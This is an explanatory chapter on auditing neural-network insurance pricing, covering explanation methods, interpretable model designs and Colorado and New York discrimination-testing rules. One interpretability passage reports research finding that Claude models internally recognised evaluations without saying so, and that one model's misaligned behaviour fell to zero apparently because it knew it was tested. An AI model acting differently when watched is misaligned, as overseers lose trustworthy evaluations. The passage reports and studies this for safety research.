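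The test can also mislead. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, examined four kinds of network that classify defects on silicon wafers. When they replaced pixels with zeros, Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on three of the networks. The fourth was a *vision transformer*, which compares patches of an image with one another, and a method that reads those comparisons directly scored 0.211 on it. But when they blurred the pixels instead, the ranking of the networks reversed.

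One likely reason is that a picture full of blank patches is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the patches as well as to the missing evidence. An insurer that reports a deletion score should therefore state how it removed the pixels, and ideally give results for two removal methods.

Jia and colleagues got the best scores, around 0.1 for every network, from RISE, a method that hides random parts of the picture many times and records how the output changes. RISE needs no access to the weights, so a regulator who could only submit photographs and see the network's output could still use it. Its advantage may be partly artificial, since RISE and the deletion test both work by hiding pixels.

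### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists, 84 percent of whom said they encountered contradictory explanations in their daily work. When an insurer prepares a rate filing, one method may attribute a high price to the customer's car and another to the customer's neighborhood. The insurer can then submit whichever explanation will cause fewer objections.

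*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the network so that different methods produce more similar explanations of it. This would make filings more consistent, but agreement between methods is poor evidence of accuracy. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM gave almost the same incorrect results in the experiment with the hidden strip.

Two ways of calculating Shapley values can even give different results for the same price when inputs are correlated. Kuo and Lupton warned about unrealistic records when they discussed shuffling and partial dependence, but the same problem affects explanations of individual prices. The 100 customers used earlier to test partial dependence plots also illustrate this problem.

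Suppose drivers licensed for less than 10 years pay $600 and the others pay $300, for an average of $450. Model 1 uses only experience. Model 2 also charges $600 to anyone under 35, which changes nobody's price because those drivers already pay $600. A 20-year-old pays $150 more than the average, and an explanation method has to divide that $150 between age and experience.

To find what age alone contributes for a 20-year-old customer, the software has to fill in the missing value for years of experience. It can draw that value from all customers or only from those who are 20.

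| Where the missing values come from | Model | Credit to age | Credit to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 1 | $0 | $150 |
| All customers | 2 | $75 | $75 |
| Similar customers | 1 | $75 | $75 |
| Similar customers | 2 | $75 | $75 |

If the values come from all customers, the two models get different explanations for identical prices, entirely because of imaginary 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. If the values come from similar customers, the explanations match, but Model 1's explanation attributes $75 to age, which the model doesn't use.

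Both calculations are mathematically correct, but they measure different things. Drawing from all customers shows which inputs the formula uses, while drawing from similar customers also gives credit to characteristics correlated with those inputs. A regulator checking whether an insurer directly used a prohibited characteristic needs the first calculation, and one looking for a stand-in may learn more from the second. The NAIC's checklist calls for Shapley plots but doesn't specify which calculation to use, so a reviewer should ask the insurer which one it used.

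Training data does little to constrain a neural network's predictions for combinations of characteristics that no customer has, and Shapley values can depend on those predictions. An insurer could therefore train the same network twice from different starting weights and get similar prices for its customers but different Shapley values. Comparing plots of the Shapley values from several training runs would reveal the difference.

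### Looking inside the network

Heat maps and Shapley values summarize how inputs relate to outputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to identify what particular parts of a network do and how they work together. If they found a unit that responded to dark streaks in a network that scores roofs, they could switch it off and score the roofs again. A change in the scores would be evidence that the unit affects them, and a heat map can't provide that kind of causal evidence. But the insurer would have to supply the network's weights, which aren't on the NAIC's checklist.

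Researchers are still far from a complete account of how a large network works. Producing one was the main goal of a research team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully describing a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the company needs usable tools sooner. Anthropic already uses tools that translate internal activity into text for some of its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

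Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and toward solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

Some researchers are more optimistic. An early image network contained a unit that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes this to ordinary design flaws. Almost none of the units in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in a redesigned version of the same size, trained on the same data, 99 to 100 percent were. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. A companion study of language models,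 *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that people can describe individual units concisely and predict when they will be active.

If these studies are right, a regulator could one day ask for a list of the units that most affect a price, with a description and a test of each. A pricing network with fewer than 100 hidden units would be much easier to start with than a language model. But describing every unit still wouldn't explain how the units combine. The studies also covered image and language models, so someone would first have to repeat the work on insurance data.

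Individual units also have limits as practical tools. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were more helpful to an auditor looking for hidden behaviors in modified models.

### Incomplete explanations that find errors

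The best argument for these methods is that even an incomplete or unreliable explanation can help people find a fault in the network, as long as someone checks that the fault is real.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it using a method that describes a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, in which one language model is trained to describe a target model's internal activity and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but didn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Even so, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output didn't mention this. The researchers confirmed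 the finding with independent methods.

The discovery was useful because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic had faced this possibility with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behavior in existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company altered the model's internal activity during the pre-release audit to counteract its awareness of being tested.

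An insurer can use heat maps in the same way. If the map for a misjudged roof highlights a tree's shadow, the insurer can edit out the shadow and score the photograph again. If the score changes, the insurer has found a real fault, whether or not Grad-CAM is reliable in general.

Maps that look normal are much weaker evidence. Suppose shadows mislead a network in 5 percent of photographs. Even if every heat map is faithful, a random sample of 10 has about a 60 percent chance of including no such case, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. A regulator who asked for 100 would have less than a 1 percent chance of missing the problem.

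## Neural networks built to be readable

An insurer can avoid unfaithful explanations by restricting a network before training it, so that anyone can read each characteristic's effect from the model itself. Such a model is *interpretable by design*. The insurer calculates prices from the same curves or tables that the regulator reads, so the explanation can't differ from the model.

### What counts as readable

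Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, argue that common definitions of interpretability are too subjective to determine whether a given model is interpretable. They define an interpretable pricing model as one that meets a set of insurance-specific requirements, which make the "cause and effect within the model" clear to people. Here, the cause is an input and the effect is the model's output. A characteristic that raises the price in the model may not cause accidents, so the insurer would still have to give the regulator a rational explanation.

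This definition doesn't require anyone to know what each weight in the network does. The table lists the six requirements and how the paper's design, the Actuarial Neural Additive Model, meets them.

| Requirement | How the model meets it |
|---|---|
| An exact description of each characteristic's effect | A separate small network for each characteristic, drawn as a curve |
| A clear description of interactions | A separate network for each chosen pair, drawn as a colored grid |
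| A ranking of characteristics by importance | The variance of each curve across customers |
| Few terms | A selection process before the final training |
| A fixed direction where one is known | Limits on the values that a curve can take |
| Smoothness | A penalty for jagged curves |

GLMs already satisfy the first three. In the paper's general formula, training looks for the model $f$ within an allowed family that minimizes

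$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_j \omega_j P_j$$

where $L$ measures the prediction error for customer $i$, $P_j$ is the penalty for violating requirement $j$, and $\omega_j$ sets the size of that penalty. An insurer can therefore enforce a requirement in two ways. It can choose a family in which every model obeys the requirement, or it can add a penalty, in which case training may accept a small violation in return for accuracy. A regulator should ask which method the insurer used, because a penalty guarantees nothing.

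### One curve for each characteristic

The design goes back to Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, who gave each input its own network and added up the results. *GAMI-Net* (2020) added networks for selected pairs of inputs. The insurance version has the same structure. Leaving out its scaling constants, the formula is

$$g(\mu) = \beta + \sum_i s_i(x_i) + \sum_{(j,k)} h_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

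where $\mu$ is the expected number or cost of claims, $g$ is the link function, $s_i$ is the network for characteristic $i$, and $h_{jk}$ is the network for a chosen pair.

The network for age takes only age as input, so the insurer can calculate its output at each age and plot the curve. Unless age also belongs to a pair, that curve is the whole effect of age for every customer. A partial dependence plot, by contrast, shows an average that may include customers who could not exist. For a model without pairs, Shapley values add no information. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, show that the Shapley values equal the curves exactly if the software fills in missing values from all customers.

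The insurer can also remove the network from the rating plan. For example, it could train a model with a log link, cut the age curve into five bands and file one relativity for each band.

| Age | Average height of the curve | Filed relativity |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 0.223 | 1.25 |
| 25 to 34 | 0.077 | 1.08 |
| 35 to 54 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 55 to 69 | −0.051 | 0.95 |
| 70 and over | 0.113 | 1.12 |

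Each relativity is $e$ raised to the power of the curve's average height. A regulator can review the five numbers like any other rating table and recompute every premium without the network.

The bands lose some detail. If the curve is at 0.40 for age 18 and 0.09 for age 24, the network's relativities for those ages are 1.49 and 1.09, but both drivers pay 1.25. With a base price of $400, the 18-year-old pays $500 instead of $597, and the 24-year-old pays $500 instead of $438. A driver's premium also drops from $500 to $432 at age 25. The insurer could avoid most of this by filing a relativity for every year of age, which would take only about 60 numbers.

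### Ruling out strange curves

In 2018 Cooksey pointed out that reversals, such as a price that briefly rises at age 52, are harder to control in a network than in a GLM. Designers have since found ways to prevent them.

Some characteristics should affect the price in only one direction. In Belgium, for example, insurers used a *bonus-malus* scale from 0 to 22, on which a higher level means a worse claims history. Laub and colleagues replace the network for such a characteristic with a *lattice*, which for a single characteristic is a row of points joined by straight lines:

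$$s(x) = (1-\gamma)\lambda_a + \gamma\lambda_{a+1}, \qquad \lambda_{a+1} \ge \lambda_a$$

The values at two neighboring points are $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_{a+1}$, and $\gamma$ is how far $x$ lies between those points, from 0 to 1. After each training step, the software moves any values that break the rule to the nearest ones that satisfy it. A line between two points can't fall if the second is at least as high as the first, so the price never drops as a customer's record gets worse.

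In *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) guarantee the direction of an input's effect while letting inputs interact freely. They limit the network's weights so that its output can't change faster than a set rate, then add a straight line that rises at least that fast. If the network's output can't fall by more than 0.02 per level, adding 0.02 per level ensures that the total never falls. They tested the method on problems ranging from social data to the decay of subatomic particles.

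A constraint of this kind requires the insurer to commit to a direction before it sees the result, which the NAIC's rational explanation does not. However, the finished curve is not evidence for the explanation, because the constraint prevented it from going the other way. If the data pointed in the opposite direction, the curve would probably come out flat. A regulator should therefore ask to see the same curve fitted without the constraint.

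Age needs a different treatment, since costs often fall through early adulthood and rise again in old age. The insurer can penalize sharp bends instead:

$$\frac{\omega}{h^2} \sum_v \big|\, s(v+h) + s(v-h) - 2\,s(v) \,\big|$$

Here $v$ runs through evenly spaced ages, and $h$ is the distance between them. If the curve is at 0 for age 51, 0.06 for 52 and 0 for 53, the bend at 52 adds 0.12 to the sum. A straight line adds nothing, however steep it is.

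Choosing the size of the penalty is difficult. Laub and colleagues tested their model on artificial data for which they knew the true curves. The model smoothed away some real turning points when the data had little noise, and its curves were more jagged than the true ones when the data had a lot of noise.

### Coefficients that differ between customers

Richman and Wüthrich (2021), in *LocalGLMnet*, keep the form of a GLM but use a network to set the coefficients for each customer:

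$$g(\mu) = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j(x)\, x_j$$

In a GLM, each $\beta_j$ is a fixed number. The network instead takes all the customer's characteristics, $x$, and produces a coefficient for each characteristic. The coefficient for being under 25 might be 0.223 for a driver with a garage and 0.30 for one who parks on the street, giving relativities of 1.25 and 1.35.

The insurer can tell any customer exactly how the model's formula arrived at the price, but the table of relativities that a regulator might ask for can be different for each customer.

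The coefficients can also be misleading. In a similar design, a network generates the weights for a linear regression, but those weights may not agree with local variations in the data. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) adds a training penalty to make them agree.

For example, let $x$ be yearly mileage in tens of thousands, and suppose the network sets its coefficient to $0.3 - 0.1x$. At 20,000 miles, the coefficient is 0.1, which looks like a surcharge for driving more, and mileage adds $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ to the sum. At 30,000 miles, the coefficient is 0 and mileage adds nothing, so the customer would pay less by driving more. In a GLM, a positive coefficient always means that the price rises with the characteristic.

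### A GLM with a capped correction

A *combined actuarial neural network* starts with an ordinary GLM and trains a network to correct it. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, give the general formula:

$$\hat{y} = \exp\left(w_{\mathrm{NN}}\, \hat{y}^{\mathrm{NN}} + w_{\mathrm{IN}} \ln \hat{y}^{\mathrm{IN}} + b\right)$$

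Here $\hat{y}^{\mathrm{IN}}$ is the GLM's prediction and $\hat{y}^{\mathrm{NN}}$ is the network's output. In the *fixed* version, both weights are 1 and $b$ is 0, so the final prediction is the GLM's prediction multiplied by $\exp(\hat{y}^{\mathrm{NN}})$.

Take the young driver with a garaged car, whose GLM premium is $450. If the network's output for this driver is 0.05, the premium becomes

$$450 \times e^{0.05} \approx 473$$

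dollars. The filed relativities explain the first $450 but not the other $23.

The insurer could file a rule that caps the correction at 10 percent either way:

$$\text{premium} = 450 \times \min\left(1.10,\ \max\left(0.90,\ e^{\hat{y}^{\mathrm{NN}}}\right)\right)$$

Whatever the network outputs, this driver pays between $405 and $495. An output of 0.30 would raise the premium to $607 without the cap, but only to $495 with it. A regulator can, without seeing the network's weights, calculate the GLM premium from the filed tables and check that the bill is within 10 percent of it.

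The cap limits the size of the network's correction but not which customers' premiums it raises. The network could add 10 percent in one neighborhood and subtract 10 percent in another. Two customers with the same $450 GLM premium would then pay $495 and $405, a gap of 22 percent. The regulator would still need to find out which customers pay more because of the network, and whether their losses support the higher price.

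The cap should limit the difference between the final premium and the original GLM premium, not just the network's output, because in the *flexible* version training also sets the weights and $b$, which changes the GLM's own relativities. If $w_{\mathrm{IN}}$ is 0.9, a filed relativity of 1.25 has the effect of $1.25^{0.9} \approx 1.22$.

An insurer can also use the correction to improve its GLM and then discard the network. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) trains a correction to outperform an existing GLM, then uses it to look for interactions the GLM lacks. The paper describes these combined models as not ready to replace insurers' GLMs, partly because people can't interpret them.

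### Turning a network into a rating table

A *surrogate model* is a simple model that approximates a complicated one. *When stakes are high* (2020) describes a way to build one for insurance. The method calculates partial dependence curves for the complicated model, groups values with similar effects into bands, and fits a GLM to the banded data. The method resembles the age example above, but it works for any model.

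Holvoet and colleagues applied the method to their most accurate network, which corrected a gradient boosting machine instead of a GLM. On Australian, Belgian and French car insurance data, the surrogate GLM predicted the number of claims slightly better than a GLM built in the usual way. The surrogate kept about a third of the network's advantage on the Australian and French data, and about a sixth on the Belgian data. The improvement over the usual GLM was statistically significant only on the French data.

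The surrogate can be far off for unusual customers. Holvoet and colleagues compared its predictions with the network's for three French drivers.

| Driver | Claims predicted by the surrogate | Claims predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| Medium risk | 0.106 | 0.101 |
| High risk | 0.361 | 0.519 |

The high-risk driver is a 72-year-old in Corsica with a bad claims record. If the insurer filed the surrogate only to explain the network and still based prices on the network's predictions, the expected claims used to price this driver's policy would be 44 percent higher than the figure from the filed tables.

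### What readability costs in accuracy

Holvoet and colleagues compared these models on four public datasets of car liability insurance. They measured error by *deviance*, a score for how far predictions are from the actual number of claims. The table averages their results over six test sets and shows the difference from an ordinary GLM, so a negative number means a smaller error than the GLM's.

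| Dataset | Boosting machine | Unconstrained network | GLM with fixed correction | GLM with flexible correction | Boosting machine with flexible correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | −0.1% | +0.3% | 0.0% | −0.4% | −0.5% |
| Belgium | −0.4% | +0.1% | −0.1% | −0.5% | −0.6% |
| France | −1.5% | −1.5% | −0.2% | −0.9% | −2.0% |
| Norway | 0.0% | +0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An insurer that used the GLM gave up at most 2 percent, and the unconstrained network did worse than the GLM on three of the four datasets. For the average cost of a claim, no model was consistently best.

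The fixed correction, which leaves the GLM untouched, improved on the GLM by at most 0.2 percent. Holvoet and colleagues did not test a cap on the correction, but because the gain was so small, a cap would probably reduce performance only slightly. A regulator could also reasonably ask whether the gain justifies adding a network that nobody can read.

These percentages make the differences look smaller than they are, because most of the error comes from chance. Krúpová and colleagues, who modeled the cost of claims with a French firm's private data, found an error of 0.8029 when they predicted the same average for everyone. The error was 0.7364 for their GLM and 0.7318 for their best model, a readable sum of curves and pairwise terms built from decision trees. The best model's error was only 0.6 percent lower than the GLM's, but its improvement over the simple average was 7 percent larger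 than the GLM's.

Laub and colleagues found that making a neural network readable did not make its predictions less accurate. They predicted the number of claims, using the same Belgian portfolio of 163,212 policies as Holvoet and colleagues.

| Model | Error score |
|---|---|
| Actuarial Neural Additive Model | 37.88 |
| Unconstrained network | 37.95 |
| LocalGLMnet | 37.97 |
| Gradient boosting machine | 37.98 |
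| Readable sum of tree-based curves | 38.01 |
| GLM | 38.03 |

The readable network scored best, but it beat the GLM by only 0.4 percent, and the comparison used a single test set with no margin of error. When Holvoet and colleagues tested the unconstrained network on this portfolio, it beat the GLM on only one of six test sets. A different split of the data could therefore have changed the ranking.

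Krúpová and colleagues got a less favorable result for neural additive models. The version they tested had an error 1.1 percent higher than the GLM's, while LocalGLMnet's error was 0.3 percent lower. The additive model was also the only one of ten models to fail a check that predictions match average claims at each price level. Missing interactions can't explain its poor result, because the GLM had none either. The insurance version of the model has a selection process and constraints that might help, but an insurer would need to show that they do on its own data.

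### Too many interactions

A sum of curves is easy to read, but each added pair makes it harder. A model with 40 characteristics has

$$\frac{40 \times 39}{2} = 780$$

possible pairs. A reviewer could in principle look at 780 colored grids, but nobody is likely to write or check a rational explanation for each. LocalGLMnet places no limit on interactions. In one example from Krúpová and colleagues, some contributions involved as many as eight characteristics at once. Looking only at the main effects gave the wrong order for the three most important.

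Surrogates can have the same problem. Holvoet and colleagues' French surrogate had nine interactions, including car brand with region and driver's age with region, while the ordinary GLM had none.

Laub and colleagues limit the number of terms in three stages. They train ten models with curves only and keep the characteristics whose curves vary most. Then they add each possible pair of those characteristics separately and keep the pairs that most reduce the error on held-back data. Finally, they retrain everything together. On the artificial data, this process discarded two irrelevant inputs and ranked the three real pairs above the other 25. The test favored the model, though, because the true formula was also a sum of one- and two-variable functions.

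On the Belgian data, the process started with 11 characteristics and produced 12 charts, seven of them curves for single characteristics and five for pairs. One pair is the car's age and the longitude of the customer's home. A reviewer can see exactly how the two combine and can ask why an old car should have a different effect on claims in the east of Belgium than in the west, but an insurer would struggle to explain it.

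Pairs also make the individual curves ambiguous. Suppose a model has a curve for driver age and a grid for driver age and car age. The insurer could raise the curve by 0.10 for drivers under 25 and lower the grid by 0.10 for the same drivers, and no premium would change. It could make the curve for a controversial characteristic look flat in the same way. Laub and colleagues add a penalty that favors one way of dividing the effects, but training doesn't have to satisfy it exactly, so a reviewer should look at a curve and its grids together.

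### Photographs and text

These designs need inputs that mean something on their own. LocalGLMnet could in principle assign a coefficient to every number in a photograph, but a regulator would learn nothing from a coefficient for the amount of red in one pixel.

An insurer can still confine the unreadable computation to one part of the model. Laub and colleagues suggest processing a photograph or text with its own network, whose output becomes one term in the sum. *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023) applies a corrected GLM to detailed driving data and notes that the correction can come from a convolutional network or a recurrent one, which is designed for sequences.

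With either structure, the regulator could see that a photograph of a roof raised the premium by exactly 8 percent and could require the insurer to cap that increase. The regulator still couldn't see what the network responded to in the photograph, so the insurer would have to test the score against roof inspections and later claims.

Holvoet and colleagues expect neural networks to be more useful for images, text and driving records than for the small tables they studied. If they are right, insurers will have the strongest reason to use networks for the inputs that these designs can't make readable.

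## Testing prices for unfair discrimination

A regulator can read every relativity in a pricing model and still not know whether one racial group pays more than another, because race isn't an input. An *outcome test* compares the prices or decisions that different groups receive, whatever kind of model produced them.

Suppose a car insurer charges renters 20 percent more than homeowners. Its rational explanation is that renters more often park on the street, where other drivers hit their cars, and its loss data support a relativity of 1.2. In group A, 60 percent of customers rent, compared with 20 percent in group B. The average relativities are

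$$\text{A: } 0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 1.0 = 1.12 \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.0 = 1.04$$

With a base price of $400, every homeowner pays $400 and every renter pays $480, whichever group they belong to. On average, group A pays $448 and group B pays $416, a gap of 7.7 percent. A reviewer could check the data source, the p-value and the explanation without learning of the gap.

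### Three meanings of discrimination

Most state rating laws use the *actuarial* sense of fairness, which only requires prices to follow expected costs. By that standard, the surcharge is fair if renters in both groups cost 20 percent more to insure than homeowners.

*Proxy discrimination* occurs when a variable predicts losses because it stands in for a protected characteristic. Suppose that renting has no effect on losses, but group A's drivers live near busier roads. Each of them costs the insurer $550 a year, whether they rent or own, and each of group B's drivers costs $350. If the groups are the same size, three-quarters of renters belong to group A, but only a third of homeowners do. The average costs are

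$$\text{Renters: } \tfrac{3}{4} \times 550 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 350 = 500 \qquad \text{Owners: } \tfrac{1}{3} \times 550 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 350 \approx 417$$

Renters cost 1.2 times as much as owners, so the insurer would find the same relativity and could write the same explanation about street parking. But a renter in group B would pay a price based on $500 of losses while costing the insurer only $350. If the insurer added group membership to its model of losses, the relativity for renting would fall to 1.0.

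A neutral rule has a *disparate impact* when it falls more heavily on one group, whatever the insurer intended. The renter surcharge has a disparate impact in both versions of the example. Legally, a gap like this usually starts an inquiry. The insurer can defend the rule by showing a legitimate business reason for it, and the other side can respond with an alternative that does less harm.

### Colorado's definition

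Colorado's SB 21-169 draws on more than one of these meanings. Its text in the Colorado Revised Statutes, *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), prohibits unfair discrimination based on race and eight other characteristics, including religion, sex and disability. Under its definition, using external consumer data, such as credit scores and home ownership, or models that use such data, is unfair if the data correlate with a protected characteristic, the result is disproportionately negative for that group, and the negative result "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses.

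The renter surcharge meets the first two conditions, and whether it meets the third depends on costs. If the loss data supported a relativity of only 1.1, cost-based averages would be 1.06 for group A and 1.02 for group B, a gap of 3.9 percent. About half of the actual gap would have no basis in cost. If the data support the full 1.2, the surcharge probably passes. It might pass even if renting is only a proxy, because group A's drivers would still cost more to insure.

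The statute sets no number for a "reasonable correlation". It leaves the tests to rules the insurance commissioner adopts for each type of insurance, and those rules must give insurers a reasonable time to fix any unfair impact. The law applies to marketing, underwriting, pricing and claims, but not to title insurance, surety bonds or most commercial policies. It doesn't require insurers to ask customers their race. Documents the state obtains under the law are confidential, so a policyholder who suspects a surcharge can't get the insurer's test results from the state. The commissioner may, however, publish aggregated data.

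### Governance rules without a test

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets rules for how insurers manage external data and the models that use it. At first, from November 2023, it applied only to life insurers. The division extended it to private car insurance and health plans in October 2025, but it doesn't cover home insurance. Its framework for detecting unfair discrimination covers only race, although the statute protects other characteristics.

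An insurer's board or a board committee must oversee the framework. The insurer keeps an inventory of its external data and models, tracks their versions, and monitors whether each model's performance drifts. It must also give customers enough information to respond to an adverse decision. Each year, an officer signs a compliance report of no more than ten pages. An insurer that can't attest to compliance submits a plan to correct the problem. The state can impose fines or revoke a license.

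The regulation also requires the insurer to describe its statistical tests for unfair discrimination, which must use standards that the Colorado Division of Insurance sets. The division has proposed such standards only for life insurance, in *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, which it released for comment in September 2023 and has not adopted.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

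Life insurers generally don't record applicants' race, so the draft required them to estimate it with *Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding* (BIFSG). The method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group. It then adjusts for how common the first name and the neighborhood are within each group:

$$P(r \mid s, f, g) \propto P(r \mid s)\, P(f \mid r)\, P(g \mid r)$$

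Here $r$ is the racial group, $s$ the surname, $f$ the first name and $g$ the location. In a simplified case with two groups, 40 percent of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are White. The applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a White person to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The weight is $0.4 \times 2 \times 3 = 2.4$ for Black and $0.6 \times 1 \times 1 = 0.6$ for White, so the estimated probability that the applicant is Black is $2.4 / 3.0$, or 80 percent.

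That is too uncertain for a decision about one person, but an outcome test only needs group averages. Errors in the estimates tend to make a gap look smaller. Suppose an insurer sorts its customers into groups A and B, and 80 percent of those it puts in A and 90 percent of those it puts in B really belong there. If the errors have nothing to do with renting, the measured averages in the renter example are

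$$0.8 \times 1.12 + 0.2 \times 1.04 = 1.104 \qquad 0.1 \times 1.12 + 0.9 \times 1.04 = 1.048$$

and the gap appears to be 5.3 percent instead of 7.7 percent.

Errors can also exaggerate a gap, because BIFSG uses the customer's address and many prices also depend on it. If an insurer charges more in a neighborhood where most people belong to group A, BIFSG will tend to classify group B residents there as group A and count their higher premiums as group A's.

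Regulators disagree about how to identify customers' race for testing. Cavanaugh, Merkord and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Perspectives on Algorithmic Bias and Unfair Discrimination*, surveyed insurance commissioners in all 50 states and received ten responses. Three rejected using BIFSG to infer race, and one respondent cited its high error rate. Another suggested asking customers to volunteer their race. Cavanaugh and colleagues noted that this could complicate the analysis, since some groups might be more willing to answer than others.

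### What would have triggered action

The draft compared Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants. Insurers could adjust for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.

| | Refused applications | Premiums |
|---|---|---|
| What the insurer models | Whether it approves the applicant | Premium per $1,000 of coverage |
| First trigger | A difference from White applicants with a p-value below 0.05 | A difference from White policyholders with a p-value below 0.05 |
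| Second trigger | A difference of at least 5 percentage points | A premium at least 5 percent above the average for all policies |
| If both apply | Test individual variables | Test individual variables |

The second trigger spares large insurers from investigating differences that are statistically significant but tiny. But a small insurer might never meet the first trigger. If it refuses 9 of 50 Black applicants (18 percent) and 45 of 450 White applicants (10 percent), the p-value is about 0.09, so the testing stops.

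The premium trigger also depends on the size of the group, because it compares the group's average premium with the average for all policies. In the renter example, group A always pays 7.7 percent more than group B. If group A makes up a tenth of the customers, its premiums are 6.9 percent above the overall average and the insurer has to test further, but if it makes up half, they are only 3.7 percent above and the insurer can stop. Comparing each group with White policyholders instead would remove the effect of group size.

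An insurer that reached both triggers would look for the cause by fitting two regressions, one with all its underwriting variables and one that also included estimated race. If the coefficient of an external variable differed between them, that variable would count as unfairly discriminatory under the draft. The insurer would then have to immediately take reasonable steps to fix the problem, and test whether the fix had worked.

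This last test has a serious flaw, because the regressions model the insurer's decisions and premiums instead of its losses. In the renter example, the premium is $400 plus $80 for renting. A regression of premiums on renting gives a coefficient of exactly $80, with or without race, so renting would pass the test even if it were purely a proxy. Real premiums are more complicated, and a linear regression fits them only approximately, so adding race would shift almost every coefficient slightly. The draft set no minimum size for that shift.

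Running the same two regressions on losses would identify the proxy. This would be practical for car insurers, which receive claims every year, but a life insurer might wait decades to have data on enough deaths.

### Where Colorado's rules stand

Insurers objected to the division's approach early on. In Morelli's *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, an actuary at the American Council of Life Insurers, a trade group, called the first governance draft "extremely prescriptive" and said the information it required would not lend itself to useful analysis. In June 2024 the council presented its own version of the testing rule, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

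The Colorado Division of Insurance has repeatedly postponed the reporting of test results. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the division excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports but expected later reports to include them. It reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now also covers car and health insurers, and lasts for each type of insurance until the division adopts a testing rule. Five years after the statute, insurers therefore had to report on their governance but not their test results.

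Colorado's broader law on automated decisions doesn't fill this gap because it exempts insurers that are subject to the insurance statute (Mondaq). Connecticut may soon require testing too. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, December 4, 2026) reports that the state's proposal would also require insurers to have a way to halt unauthorized AI actions.

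### New York's three steps

New York's Department of Financial Services adopted Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on July 11, 2024. It sets out what the department expects from insurers that use AI or external consumer data in underwriting and pricing. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024), in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance*, describe a three-step assessment:

1. The insurer checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on similar customers or on a protected group. If not, it can stop.
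2. If there is such an effect, the insurer looks for a legitimate and lawful reason for it. If it finds none, it must change the system and start again.
3. If there is a good reason, the insurer searches for a less discriminatory method that would still meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should switch and test again. Otherwise, it repeats the search at least once a year.

An insurer tests a system before putting it into use, regularly afterward, and whenever it makes a material change. It needs to test only for characteristics it knows or can reasonably infer from data it already has. The letter mentions a version of the name-and-address method without endorsing it.

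The letter sets no numerical threshold for unfair discrimination. It encourages insurers to use several statistical measures, including the *adverse impact ratio*, which compares how often two groups get the better outcome, and the *standardized mean difference*, which divides the gap between their averages by the typical spread. These measures can give very different impressions of the renter surcharge, if nothing else affects the price:

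| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average price | $448 compared with $416 | 7.7 percent |
| Adverse impact ratio | 40 percent of group A avoids the surcharge, compared with 80 percent of group B | 0.50 |
| Standardized mean difference | $32 divided by a spread of about $36 | 0.89 |

An insurer that reported only the first row could call the gap modest, but the second row shows that group A customers are half as likely to avoid the surcharge. A regulator should ask for all three rows, and for the threshold the insurer chose before seeing the results.

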